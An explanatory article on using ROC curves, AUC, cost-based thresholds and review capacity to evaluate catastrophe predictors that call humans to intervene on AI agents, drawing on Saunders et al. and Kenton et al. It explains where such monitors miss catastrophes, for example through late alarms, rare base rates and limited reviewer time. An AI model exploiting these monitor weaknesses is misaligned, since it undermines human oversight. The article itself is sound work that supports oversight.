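# ROC analysis for evaluating catastrophe predictors that trigger human intervention

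## Alarms, their errors and the ROC curve

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis measures how well a numerical score separates two kinds of case, such as sick and healthy patients. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, and medicine and machine learning later adopted it. AI safety researchers use it to evaluate catastrophe predictors, which are classifiers that score a state, an action or a whole run of an AI system for danger and raise an alarm when the score is high enough. The alarm usually calls a human, who can stop the system or take over from it. In some designs, the alarm automatically blocks the action, halts the system or redirects it.

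People build catastrophe predictors because they cannot watch everything. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) points out that no human can oversee a learning program for 100 million time steps. In its experiments, a person watched for about four and a half hours, and then a classifier that imitated the person's decisions took over. A predictor that replaces constant watching with occasional calls has to catch the catastrophes without calling the human unnecessarily. An ROC curve shows how well it meets both requirements.

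### An agent that calls for help

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) used a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right without falling into lava. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, controlled the character. Falling into the lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time as an acceptable failure. Agents trained on a few levels still fell into the lava on new ones, so the researchers considered a setup in which the agent calls a human when a fall looks likely.

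The setup has four parts: a score, a threshold, an alarm and an intervention. The score is a number, computed at every step, that should be high when a fall is near. Here it came from the outputs of five separately trained agents. A person chooses the threshold, and the alarm is on when the score is at or above it and off otherwise. The intervention is whatever the human does next. Kenton and colleagues imagined the intervention but did not test it, so their ROC curves describe only the score and the alarms it would produce.

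The same researchers built a predictor that needed no human. In a small grid world with one lava cell, a classifier estimated the probability that the agent's chosen move would end in catastrophe. If the estimate exceeded a threshold (0.5 in their worked example), the program blocked the move and checked the next-best one. If no move passed, it ended the episode.

People also decide what counts as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, the overseer may allow a car that is learning to drive to go too slowly, but never to hit a pedestrian.

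### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Each case either raises an alarm or does not, and a catastrophe either follows or does not. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Catastrophe follows | No catastrophe follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), or false alarm |
| **No alarm** | False negative (FN), or miss | True negative (TN) |

The tester must make two choices before filling in this table. The first is the prediction window, the number of steps within which a catastrophe must occur to count as one that "follows" an alarm. With a window of ten steps, an alarm eleven steps before a fall is a false alarm. The second is the alarm unit, which is whether a step, an action, a run or a whole task counts as one case. If the unit is a step, even a false positive rate of 1 per cent means about one false alarm in every hundred safe steps, and a single run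 may be longer than that.

The standard measures are ratios of the four counts:

- The true positive rate, also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of catastrophes that raise an alarm: TP/(TP + FN). The miss rate is one minus this.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm: FP/(FP + TN). Specificity is one minus this.
- Precision is the share of alarms that a real catastrophe follows: TP/(TP + FP).
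- The base rate is the share of all cases that are catastrophes: (TP + FN) divided by the total.

A person answering alarms experiences their precision directly, and precision depends on the base rate. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, illustrates this with a jungle guide who correctly identifies 95 per cent of poisonous frogs and 80 per cent of harmless ones. In a jungle where 500 of 1,000 frogs are poisonous, 83 per cent of her warnings are right. Where only 250 are poisonous, 61 per cent are right, although her skill is the same.

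A miss lets the harm happen. Kenton and colleagues note that a false alarm can waste the human's time or lead to a worse action than the agent would have taken. In their grid world, the agent with the blocking classifier ended in lava less often than the agent without it, but once training covered more than 100 environments it also reached its goal less often. They suspect that the classifier blocked too many safe moves and so ended some episodes early. Saunders and colleagues balanced misses against false alarms by trial. One can start with a very low threshold, so that the classifier misses almost nothing, and raise it until the agent can learn its task.

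When a human responds to an alarm and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell from the record whether the human prevented one or the alarm was false. To measure a predictor's errors, a tester therefore has to let runs play out without intervention, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a real road.

### Drawing the curve from ten cases

Suppose a predictor has scored ten cases and the tester knows how each one ended. Four ended in catastrophe, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six ended safely, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

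With the threshold at 0.6, the four cases scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 raise an alarm. They include three of the four catastrophes, so the true positive rate is 3/4, and one of the six safe cases, so the false positive rate is 1/6. The predictor misses the catastrophe scored 0.3.

These two rates give one point on a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The ROC curve starts at a threshold above 0.9, where there are no alarms and both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time traces the rest of the curve. Each newly flagged catastrophe moves the point up by 1/4, and each newly flagged safe case moves it right by 1/6.

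| Threshold | Case that joins the alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | catastrophe | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | safe | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.7 | catastrophe | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.6 | catastrophe | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | safe | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.4 | safe | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.3 | catastrophe | 1 | 3/6 |
| 0.2 | safe | 1 | 4/6 |
| 0.1 | safe | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0.05 | safe | 1 | 1 |

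The result is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. It never moves down or left, because lowering the threshold never removes an alarm. In use, the predictor has one threshold, which corresponds to one point on the staircase, called its operating point. One way to choose that point is to set a false-alarm budget, the highest false positive rate the operator will accept. With a budget of 1/5, the best threshold here is 0.6, which catches three of the four catastrophes. To catch the fourth, the operator must accept alarms on half of the safe cases.

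### What the area means

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the staircase in one number. Each safe case contributes a vertical strip 1/6 wide, whose height is the share of catastrophes that score above that case. The height is 1/4 for the safe case at 0.8, 3/4 for each of those at 0.5 and 0.4, and 1 for each of the remaining three. The heights add up to 4.75, so the AUC is 4.75/6 = 19/24, or about 0.79.

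Counting pairs gives the same number as measuring the area. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a catastrophe with a safe case. The catastrophe at 0.9 outscores all six safe cases, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore five each, and the one at 0.3 outscores three, so the catastrophe has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs. The two results must agree because the height of each strip is the share of catastrophes that outscore one safe case, and the area is the average of those heights.

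In general, if C is the score of a randomly chosen catastrophe and S the score of a randomly chosen safe case, then

AUC = P(C > S) + ½ P(C = S).

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this to radiologists, with diseased and healthy patients in place of catastrophes and safe cases. It stressed that the equality holds whatever the distributions of the scores. It also showed that the area is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.

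Their worked example shows why ties count half. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each normal patient with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal patient higher in 2,487 pairs and gave equal ratings in 310. Counting each tie as a half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893. On the plot, normal and abnormal patients with the same rating become alarms at the same threshold, so the curve moves along a diagonal that leaves half of the rectangle beneath it.

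An AUC of 1 means that every catastrophe scores higher than every safe case. Some threshold then separates the two groups without error, although the operator still has to find it. An AUC of 0.5 means that a random catastrophe scores higher than a random safe case only half the time. Scores assigned at random give a curve near the diagonal, where any threshold that catches 30 per cent of catastrophes also raises alarms on about 30 per cent of safe cases. An AUC well below 0.5 indicates that safe cases tend to score higher than catastrophes, and reversing the scores gives a useful predictor.

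AUC does not depend on the threshold, because the curve includes every threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the operating point but leaves the area at 19/24. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring all ten scores would give the same curve. For the same reason, a score of 0.9 from a predictor with a high AUC need not mean a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe.

AUC also does not depend on the base rate, because the true positive rate uses only catastrophes and the false positive rate uses only safe cases. Suppose that each of the six safe cases occurred ten times. At a threshold of 0.6 there would be ten false alarms among 60 safe cases, so the false positive rate would still be 1/6. The ROC curve would not change, but precision would fall from 3/4 to 3/13, about 23 per cent.

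This holds only while the scores within each group keep the same distribution, which can change in a new setting. Krupinski describes radiologists who move to Arizona. Lung cancer appears on a chest X-ray as a white spot, but so does Valley Fever, a fungal infection common in deserts, so at first the newcomers call nearly everything cancer. The move changes the proportion of patients without cancer and also makes those patients harder to recognise. A predictor's AUC can fall in the same way if a new setting has more safe situations that look dangerous.

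Two predictors can also have the same area but behave differently. If the six safe scores from the example stay the same but the four catastrophes score 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.07, the first three catastrophes outscore all six safe cases and the last outscores one, which again gives 19 correctly ordered pairs out of 24. With a threshold of 0.85, this new predictor catches three catastrophes with no false alarms, whereas the original can catch only one without raising a false alarm. To catch all four, however, the new predictor must raise alarms on 5/6 of the safe cases, against 1/2 for the original. An operator who can accept few false alarms should therefore prefer the new predictor, while one who cannot tolerate a miss should prefer the original. AUC alone cannot guide either choice because it is the same for both predictors. Krupinski describes one remedy, partial AUC, which measures the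 area only up to an acceptable false positive rate.

### From radar to machine learning

The word "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" comes from radar. After the Second World War, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how well people could pick out weak signals from noise, as radar and sonar operators had to do (Acoustics Today, 2015). According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended the work into a general theory of how people detect and discriminate sensations, which they set out in a 1966 book.

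Psychologists needed the theory because a simple count of correct answers depends both on how well a person can tell signal from noise and on how readily the person says yes. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One participant recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 per cent of the new ones, giving an overall accuracy of 84 per cent. Another recognises 98 per cent but wrongly claims 50 per cent, giving an accuracy of 74 per cent. If memory strength follows two bell curves of equal width, one for old faces and one for new, both participants' results fit curves whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. Under that assumption, their memories are equally good, and they differ only in how much evidence they require before saying yes. In alarm terms, they have different thresholds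 on the same ROC curve, which has an AUC of about 0.92.

Soon after the war, radiologists compared four imaging techniques for tuberculosis screening. Krupinski reports that readers disagreed so much with each other, and with their own earlier readings, that nobody could determine which technique was best. This problem led medicine to ROC analysis, which Lee Lusted introduced to the field in the 1960s. By Wixted's account, it became the standard way to assess diagnostic tests in the 1970s and 1980s. Hanley and McNeil's article on the meaning of the area under the curve dates from this period. Machine learning took up the method later, and Bradley (1997) examined AUC as a measure of how well learning programs perform in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*. In 2019, Kenton and colleagues applied this standard tool to a newer problem, an agent's calls for human help.

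A catastrophe predictor warns of an event that has not happened yet, whereas radiologists, in an older use of ROC analysis, rate images for disease that is already present. The predictor's alarm is useful only if somebody can still prevent the event.

### Catastrophes that a late alarm can avert

Some catastrophes can be avoided until the last step. Saunders and colleagues call these "locally avoidable", or in plainer terms, late-avoidable. Their example comes from the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They declared a zone at the bottom of the screen forbidden, and an agent whose paddle is about to enter it can still move up. They call catastrophes such as losing a point "non-local", or in plainer terms, early-determined. Just before the ball passes the paddle, the agent often can no longer reach it, and the critical mistake may lie hundreds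 of frames back.

Their experiments used only late-avoidable catastrophes, which made the overseer's job much easier. The human had to recognise imminent danger and supply an action that averted it, which took no skill at the game. The human still needed time to react, so the researchers slowed the games down while a person was in charge. To prevent an early-determined catastrophe, an overseer would have to understand the game well enough to spot the agent's mistake when it happens. They note that driving involves both kinds of catastrophe.

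Kenton and colleagues used two environments that differ in how soon the catastrophe follows the agent's mistake. In the grid world, the agent enters the lava exactly one step after choosing the wrong move, so blocking that move is enough. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava later. OATML, the Oxford research group that carried out the study, says that the delay is about five steps and that the agent cannot change where it lands while in mid-air.

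In a catastrophe like the CoinRun fall, the onset is when the failure begins, here the jump, and the harm comes with the landing. Lead time is the time from the first alarm to either the onset or the harm, and a test has to specify which. An alarm two steps before the landing has a positive lead time before the harm, but it comes about three steps after the onset, when neither the agent nor a human at the controls can change the outcome.

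The ROC curve does not show how long before a catastrophe an alarm is raised. A predictor with a prediction window of one step that raises an alarm one step before every landing in lava, and at no other time, has an AUC of 1. Its alarms alone prevent no falls, but in the grid world they would prevent all of them if something blocked the move after each alarm.

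## Choosing a threshold when catastrophes are rare

An ROC curve shows all of a predictor's possible operating points but not which one to choose. The choice also depends on how often catastrophes occur and how harmful misses and false alarms are. When catastrophes are rare, the acceptable false positive rates usually fill only a thin strip at the left edge of the plot.

### The expected cost of an operating point

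Let π be the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. A random case is a catastrophe with probability π, and the predictor misses it with probability 1 − TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. The case is safe with probability 1 − π, and then it raises an alarm with probability FPR, the false positive rate. The expected cost per case is therefore

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × F.

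Provost and Fawcett use this formula in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to compare classifiers when nobody knows the future costs exactly. The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, and the cost of an error includes any benefit lost because of it.

Lowering the threshold a little raises both rates. If the true positive rate goes up by ΔT and the false positive rate by ΔF, the operator saves π × M × ΔT and pays (1 − π) × F × ΔF. The change is worth making as long as

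ΔT/ΔF > ((1 − π)/π) × (F/M).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. On a smooth curve that flattens steadily from left to right, the operator should lower the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right. Rarer catastrophes or more harmful false alarms make that value larger, so the best point moves left, towards fewer alarms. More harmful misses move it right. Provost and Fawcett's example has five negative cases for every positive one. If the two errors are equally bad, the best point is where the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5.

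A rough idea of the costs is often enough to choose a classifier. With the same five-to-one ratio, Provost and Fawcett suppose that a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250. The target slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and in their example one classifier is best over that whole range, so only its threshold needs adjusting. If the slope could instead lie anywhere from 1/2 to 3, three different classifiers would each be best over part of the range.

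A curve drawn from test data is a staircase, and some of its corners are never the best choice. Provost and Fawcett find the useful ones by stretching straight lines over the top of the staircase, which gives its convex hull. For the ten cases in the previous section, the hull runs through the points for thresholds 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its slope is 3 between 0.9 and 0.6, and 3/4 between 0.6 and 0.3. Four of the ten cases were catastrophes, so if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the target slope is 6/4 = 1.5 and the best threshold is 0.6. If a miss is ten times as bad, the target slope falls to 0.15 and the best threshold is 0.3. If the curve stays the same but only one case in 10,000 is a catastrophe, the operator should keep the threshold at 0.9 unless a miss is more than 3,333 times as bad as a false alarm, and should lower it to 0.3 only if a miss is more than 13,332 times as bad.

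An operator can also reach points on the hull between its corners by choosing randomly between thresholds. Flipping a fair coin for each case to choose between thresholds 0.6 and 0.3 gives, on average, a false positive rate of 1/3 and a true positive rate of 7/8. At that false positive rate, the ROC staircase reaches a true positive rate of only 3/4.

If the score is a trustworthy probability p of catastrophe, the same reasoning implies that an alarm is justified in a single case when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is greater than F/(F + M). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the patient should have the procedure when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. If a missed catastrophe is 10,000 times as harmful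 as a false alarm, any risk above about one in 10,000 justifies an alarm.

The cost formula assumes that every alarm on a catastrophe prevents it. If the human instead prevents only a share r of the catastrophes that trigger an alarm, and answering any alarm costs F, then rM − F replaces M in the target slope. If a predictor's alarms come too late, r is near zero and no threshold makes the predictor worth using.

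### One catastrophe in 10,000 actions

If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a million actions include 100 catastrophes and 999,900 safe actions. A predictor that catches 90 per cent of catastrophes and raises alarms on 1 per cent of safe actions would catch 90 catastrophes, miss 10 and raise 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 90/10,089, or about 0.9 per cent. At five minutes per alarm, people would spend about 840 hours answering alarms.

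The odds that an alarm is real are the odds of a catastrophe before the alarm, multiplied by the ratio of the two rates:

(real alarms)/(false alarms) = (π/(1 − π)) × (TPR/FPR).

The odds that an alarm is real are therefore (1/9,999) × 90, or about 0.009. For half of the alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Improving sensitivity helps far less, because catching all 100 catastrophes would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1 per cent.

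Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a program that never raises an alarm is right about 99.99 per cent of these actions, while the predictor is right about only 99.0 per cent. Provost and Fawcett make the same point about data with 999 negative cases for each positive, where always answering "negative" is 99.9 per cent accurate. They note that imbalances of 100 to one are common in fraud detection and that imbalances of more than a million to one have been reported in some applications.

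An alarm can be worth using even if its precision is below 1 per cent. Compared with having no alarm, this predictor prevents 90 catastrophes and adds 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss does more than about 111 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe if a miss means a deleted customer database and a false alarm takes up a minute of a reviewer's time. However, the formula does not account for reviewers losing attention, and a reviewer who has seen 99 false alarms will probably look less carefully at the hundredth alarm.

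### Equal areas and unequal detection

Suppose that the scores of safe actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of catastrophes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between a random catastrophe's score and a random safe action's score is then also normal, with mean μ and variance 1 + σ², so

AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)),

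where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A narrow predictor might give catastrophes scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a wide one might give them scores with a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2. In the formula, 2/√2 and 3.16/√5 are both about 1.41, so both predictors would have an AUC of 0.92.

A false positive rate of 1 per cent requires a threshold of 2.33. This is a third of a standard deviation above the narrow predictor's average score for catastrophes, so the narrow predictor catches about 37 per cent of them. It is 0.42 standard deviations below the wide predictor's average score for catastrophes, so the wide predictor catches about 66 per cent.

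| False positive rate | Catastrophes caught, narrow | Catastrophes caught, wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 20 per cent. Below that rate the wide predictor is better, by a factor of nine at the top of the table, and above it the narrow one is slightly better. AUC doesn't show this because it gives every false positive rate the same weight. The strip from 0 to 1 per cent can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a small advantage across the rest of the plot can outweigh any difference within the strip.

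ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of classifiers on ten public datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold. He explains that people often improve a classifier in small steps, so the curves they compare are similar and tend to cross. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the measured curve of a machine learning classifier quite often dips below the diagonal near 0 or 1. A dip near 0, at the left edge, means that choosing the cases with the highest scores finds catastrophes less well than choosing at random.

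### Alternatives to the total area

The simplest alternative is to set a limit on the false-alarm rate and compare the predictors' sensitivity within it (the Neyman-Pearson criterion). This requires no estimate of M or F, but someone has to justify the limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, the wide predictor has a sensitivity of 66 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the other.

An operator who has promised to catch nearly every catastrophe can instead fix the miss rate and compare false alarms. If at most 5 per cent of catastrophes may be missed, the narrow predictor raises alarms on 36 per cent of safe actions and the wide one on 55 per cent, which reverses their ranking. Even the narrow predictor would raise about 360,000 false alarms over a million actions, so a miss limit that sounds modest can require more reviewers than an operator could provide.

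Dividing the partial AUC by its maximum false positive rate gives the average sensitivity up to that limit. For a limit of 1 per cent, the average is about 26 per cent for the narrow predictor and 60 per cent for the wide one. This measure is useful when the operator knows the upper end of the budget but not the exact figure. It treats all false positive rates up to the limit as equally likely, and if the limit is too high, it has the same problem as the total AUC.

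Youden's index is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. People often choose the threshold that maximises it, where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. By the cost formula, that threshold is best only if M/F = (1 − π)/π. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, maximising Youden's index therefore means treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, and changing that ratio whenever the base rate changes. For the narrow predictor, this gives a threshold of 1, which catches 84 per cent of catastrophes and raises alarms on 16 per cent of safe actions. Hand objects to choosing costs this way because it rests on convenience and ignores how serious the errors are. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) similarly distinguishes accuracy, which Youden's index and ROC analysis assess, from the usefulness of a prediction model.

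A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. For a given base rate, each point on it corresponds to one point on the ROC curve, but changing the base rate changes the precision-recall curve. If a test set contains as many catastrophes as safe runs, its precision figures do not apply to a system where one run in 10,000 is a catastrophe. The tester has to recompute precision from the true and false positive rates, using the system's base rate.

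Net benefit brings the costs back in. Vickers and Elkin introduced it to medicine in 2006 as part of a method named decision curve analysis. The decision-maker states a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which intervening would be worthwhile. If w is the odds at that probability, then, in the form given by *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*,

net benefit = TPR × π − FPR × (1 − π) × w.

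Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who subtracted the losses due to false positives from the profits due to true positives. Here, w is F/M, and net benefit equals π − (expected cost)/M. Ranking operating points by net benefit therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected cost.

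Over a million actions, the predictor with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate catches 90 catastrophes and raises 9,999 false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarms offset about 10 catches, which leaves a net benefit of 80 catches. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, they offset about 100 catches, and the operator would do better with no alarm at all. If a miss is more than about 99,000 times as bad, an alarm on every action would be better than this predictor. Equivalently, the predictor is worth using if the lowest risk that justifies an alarm is between 0.001 per cent, the chance of catastrophe when the predictor raises no alarm, and 0.9 per cent, its precision.

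A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, so the analyst does not have to choose just one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) presents it as a method that works directly on a dataset, without the external data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis usually requires. It also reveals errors that AUC cannot detect. A doctor who acts on a predicted risk needs the model to rank patients correctly and give accurate risks, but AUC measures only the ranking. The article *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer at biopsy. One had the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted risks were partly miscalibrated, meaning they did not match the observed frequencies.

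### Hand's objection to AUC

Hand accepts that AUC can mislead when curves cross, but his main objection is that comparing classifiers by AUC amounts to assuming different misclassification costs for different classifiers.

Hand starts from the fact that the best threshold depends on the ratio of the harm of a missed catastrophe to the harm of a wasted call. When the ratio is unknown, one can choose a distribution of plausible ratios and average the lowest achievable loss over it. Hand shows that AUC is a rescaled version of such an average. If the thresholds have the same distribution as the classifier's own scores over all cases, the average loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). Converting those thresholds back into harm ratios gives a distribution that differs from one classifier to the next, because it depends on their scores, even though the relative harm of the two errors does not depend on the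 classifier. Hand likens ranking classifiers by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and declaring the one with the larger number taller.

In one of his examples, two ROC curves both have an area of 0.75. The implied distribution for one curve puts a weight of about 0.7 on the two errors being equally serious, while the distribution for the other puts no weight there. He also compares two models that predict whether bank customers will turn out to be good or bad. The second model has the higher AUC, 0.591 to 0.567, but the first scores higher on the H-measure, which he proposed, 0.038 to 0.035.

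The H-measure averages a classifier's loss over a distribution of how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. It uses the same distribution for all classifiers and rescales the average loss so that 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Hand's default is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks where the two errors are equally serious. That default is a poor fit for catastrophes because it gives a chance of only about three in a million that a miss is at least 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm. Hand recommends that researchers who know more about how serious the errors are use their own distribution and report the default result alongside it. His suggestion for cases where misses are worse, Beta(4,2), peaks where a miss is only three times as serious as a false alarm. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later revised the default.

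Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that the operator always uses the best threshold for the costs. They call this overly optimistic, because users may not know how to find the best threshold, and a threshold that was best on one dataset may not be best on the next. Their alternative picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold. Separately, it picks the relative weight of the two errors, with the base rate already included, uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then

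(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4,

and neither distribution depends on costs that vary with the classifier. Even a perfect predictor has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one. Flach and colleagues also show that the H-measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that a Beta(2,2) distribution is no less arbitrary than a uniform one.

The reply defends AUC mathematically, but the situation it describes would be strange for an alarm. If catastrophes are rare, a randomly chosen case is almost always safe, so half of the time the threshold would raise alarms on more than half of the safe actions. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) make a similar criticism in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure ...?* They again argue that AUC is incoherent, this time without relying on costs, but grant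 that it is coherent when an organisation can examine only a certain proportion of cases, because the threshold then has to vary with the classifier to produce that proportion. Using AUC there assumes that the organisation is as likely to examine nearly everyone as nearly no one, which they consider inappropriate for real screening. If the proportion is known in advance, they recommend measures calculated directly from the counts of hits and errors.

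Hand's earlier article shows that if every proportion of actions sent for review is equally likely, the average sensitivity is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, where π is the proportion of actions that are catastrophic. When catastrophes are rare, this is almost exactly the AUC. An AUC of 0.92 therefore means that a team would catch about 92 per cent of catastrophes on average if its capacity were equally likely to be anything from none of the actions to all of them. A small team that can review only one action in 1,000 is at the extreme low end of that range, so this average describes its situation poorly.

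### Precision-recall curves and rare events

A common recommendation for rare events is to replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) supports this by comparing two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets, but its precision falls from 0.6 on the first to 0.33 on the second. The paper argues that readers of ROC plots draw the wrong conclusion from a high specificity, whereas precision shows directly how far to trust a positive prediction. On a precision-recall plot, the line for random guessing lies at the base rate. If one case in 10,000 is a catastrophe, that line is at a precision of 0.01 per cent, so a predictor with a precision of 0.9 per cent is 90 times better than chance,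 but more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the broader claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better measure than AUC whenever positives are rare, in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that the two areas weight errors differently. AUC is one minus the average false positive rate when each catastrophe's score is used in turn as the threshold. AUPRC also averages over these thresholds, but it divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that score above the threshold, so errors among the highest scores count for more.

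The ten cases show the effect. From the highest score to the lowest, they are catastrophe, safe, catastrophe, catastrophe, safe, safe, catastrophe, and then three safe cases. Swapping the second and third cases corrects one mistake and raises the AUC from 19/24 to 20/24, as does swapping the sixth and seventh instead. Average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.75 to 0.83 with the swap near the top, but only to 0.77 with the one further down.

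McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on the use, not the base rate. They recommend AUC when nobody knows how the classifier will be used, and also when misses do great harm. In the second case the operator will set a low threshold, so ranking mistakes among the top scores will not change which cases are missed. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are costly and only the top cases go forward, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. In a literature search, they found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

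They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher base rate. They simulated two groups, one with 5 per cent positives and the other with 1 per cent, then repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the version with the best AUPRC. AUC fell within the group with the lower base rate. The effect on real datasets was milder, and mixed where the base rates were close. An operator who watches for both a fairly common failure and a much rarer one could have the same problem if they chose a predictor that improves only on the common failure.

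The two articles conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly address what readers conclude from a plot. McDermott and colleagues object to using a single area to choose between models, and they concede that AUC values can look misleadingly high on imbalanced data. A precision-recall curve can therefore show an alarm's workload better than a ROC curve does, even where AUPRC is the wrong number to maximise.

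### An alarm with a fixed review capacity

A catastrophe alarm does not fit neatly into either of the uses McDermott and colleagues distinguish. Their advice favours AUC when misses are very harmful, as they are here. But that advice assumes the operator is free to set a low threshold, which isn't possible with a small review team.

The cost formula can give a threshold that raises far more alarms than anyone can answer. The table shows the threshold that minimizes cost for the narrow predictor, over a million actions of which 100 are catastrophes.

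| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Catastrophes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 15,700 |
| 10,000 | 84 | 159,000 |

The formula charges the same price for the last false alarm as for the first. A team that can answer 1,000 alarms has no good way to answer 159,000. Provost and Fawcett treat this as a separate problem, in which a workforce can process K cases and the aim is to give it the best K. With P catastrophes and N safe actions, the operator maximises the true positive rate subject to

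TPR × P + FPR × N ≤ K.

When catastrophes are rare, the first term is tiny, and the limit is almost the same as capping the false-alarm rate at K/N. If K is 1,000 in a million actions, that cap is about 0.1 per cent. The narrow predictor then catches about 14 of the 100 catastrophes and the wide one about 51, although both have an AUC of 0.92.

With the capacity fixed, ROC and precision-recall rank predictors the same way. If two predictors each raise 1,000 alarms on data containing 100 catastrophes, precision is catches divided by 1,000 and sensitivity is catches divided by 100, so the predictor with more catches scores higher on both. Hand's dispute with Flach and colleagues is also no longer relevant, because it concerns how to average over thresholds that nobody has chosen yet. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise choosing thresholds by a method that matches what is known about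 the conditions of use, and then comparing the expected losses. For a team of known size, this means comparing how many catastrophes each predictor catches within the team's capacity. AUC remains reasonable for an early comparison of scoring methods, before anyone knows how many alarms people can answer.

Provost and Fawcett point out that with a fixed K, a change in the number of cases alone can change which classifier is best. If the same team had only 2,500 actions to cover, it could review 40 per cent of them, and the narrow predictor would be the better choice. The operator of a live alarm also cannot wait until the end of the day to pick the 1,000 highest scores, so the threshold has to come from earlier data, and the number of alarms will vary around the target. Test results at such low false positive rates are also uncertain when the test contains few catastrophes.

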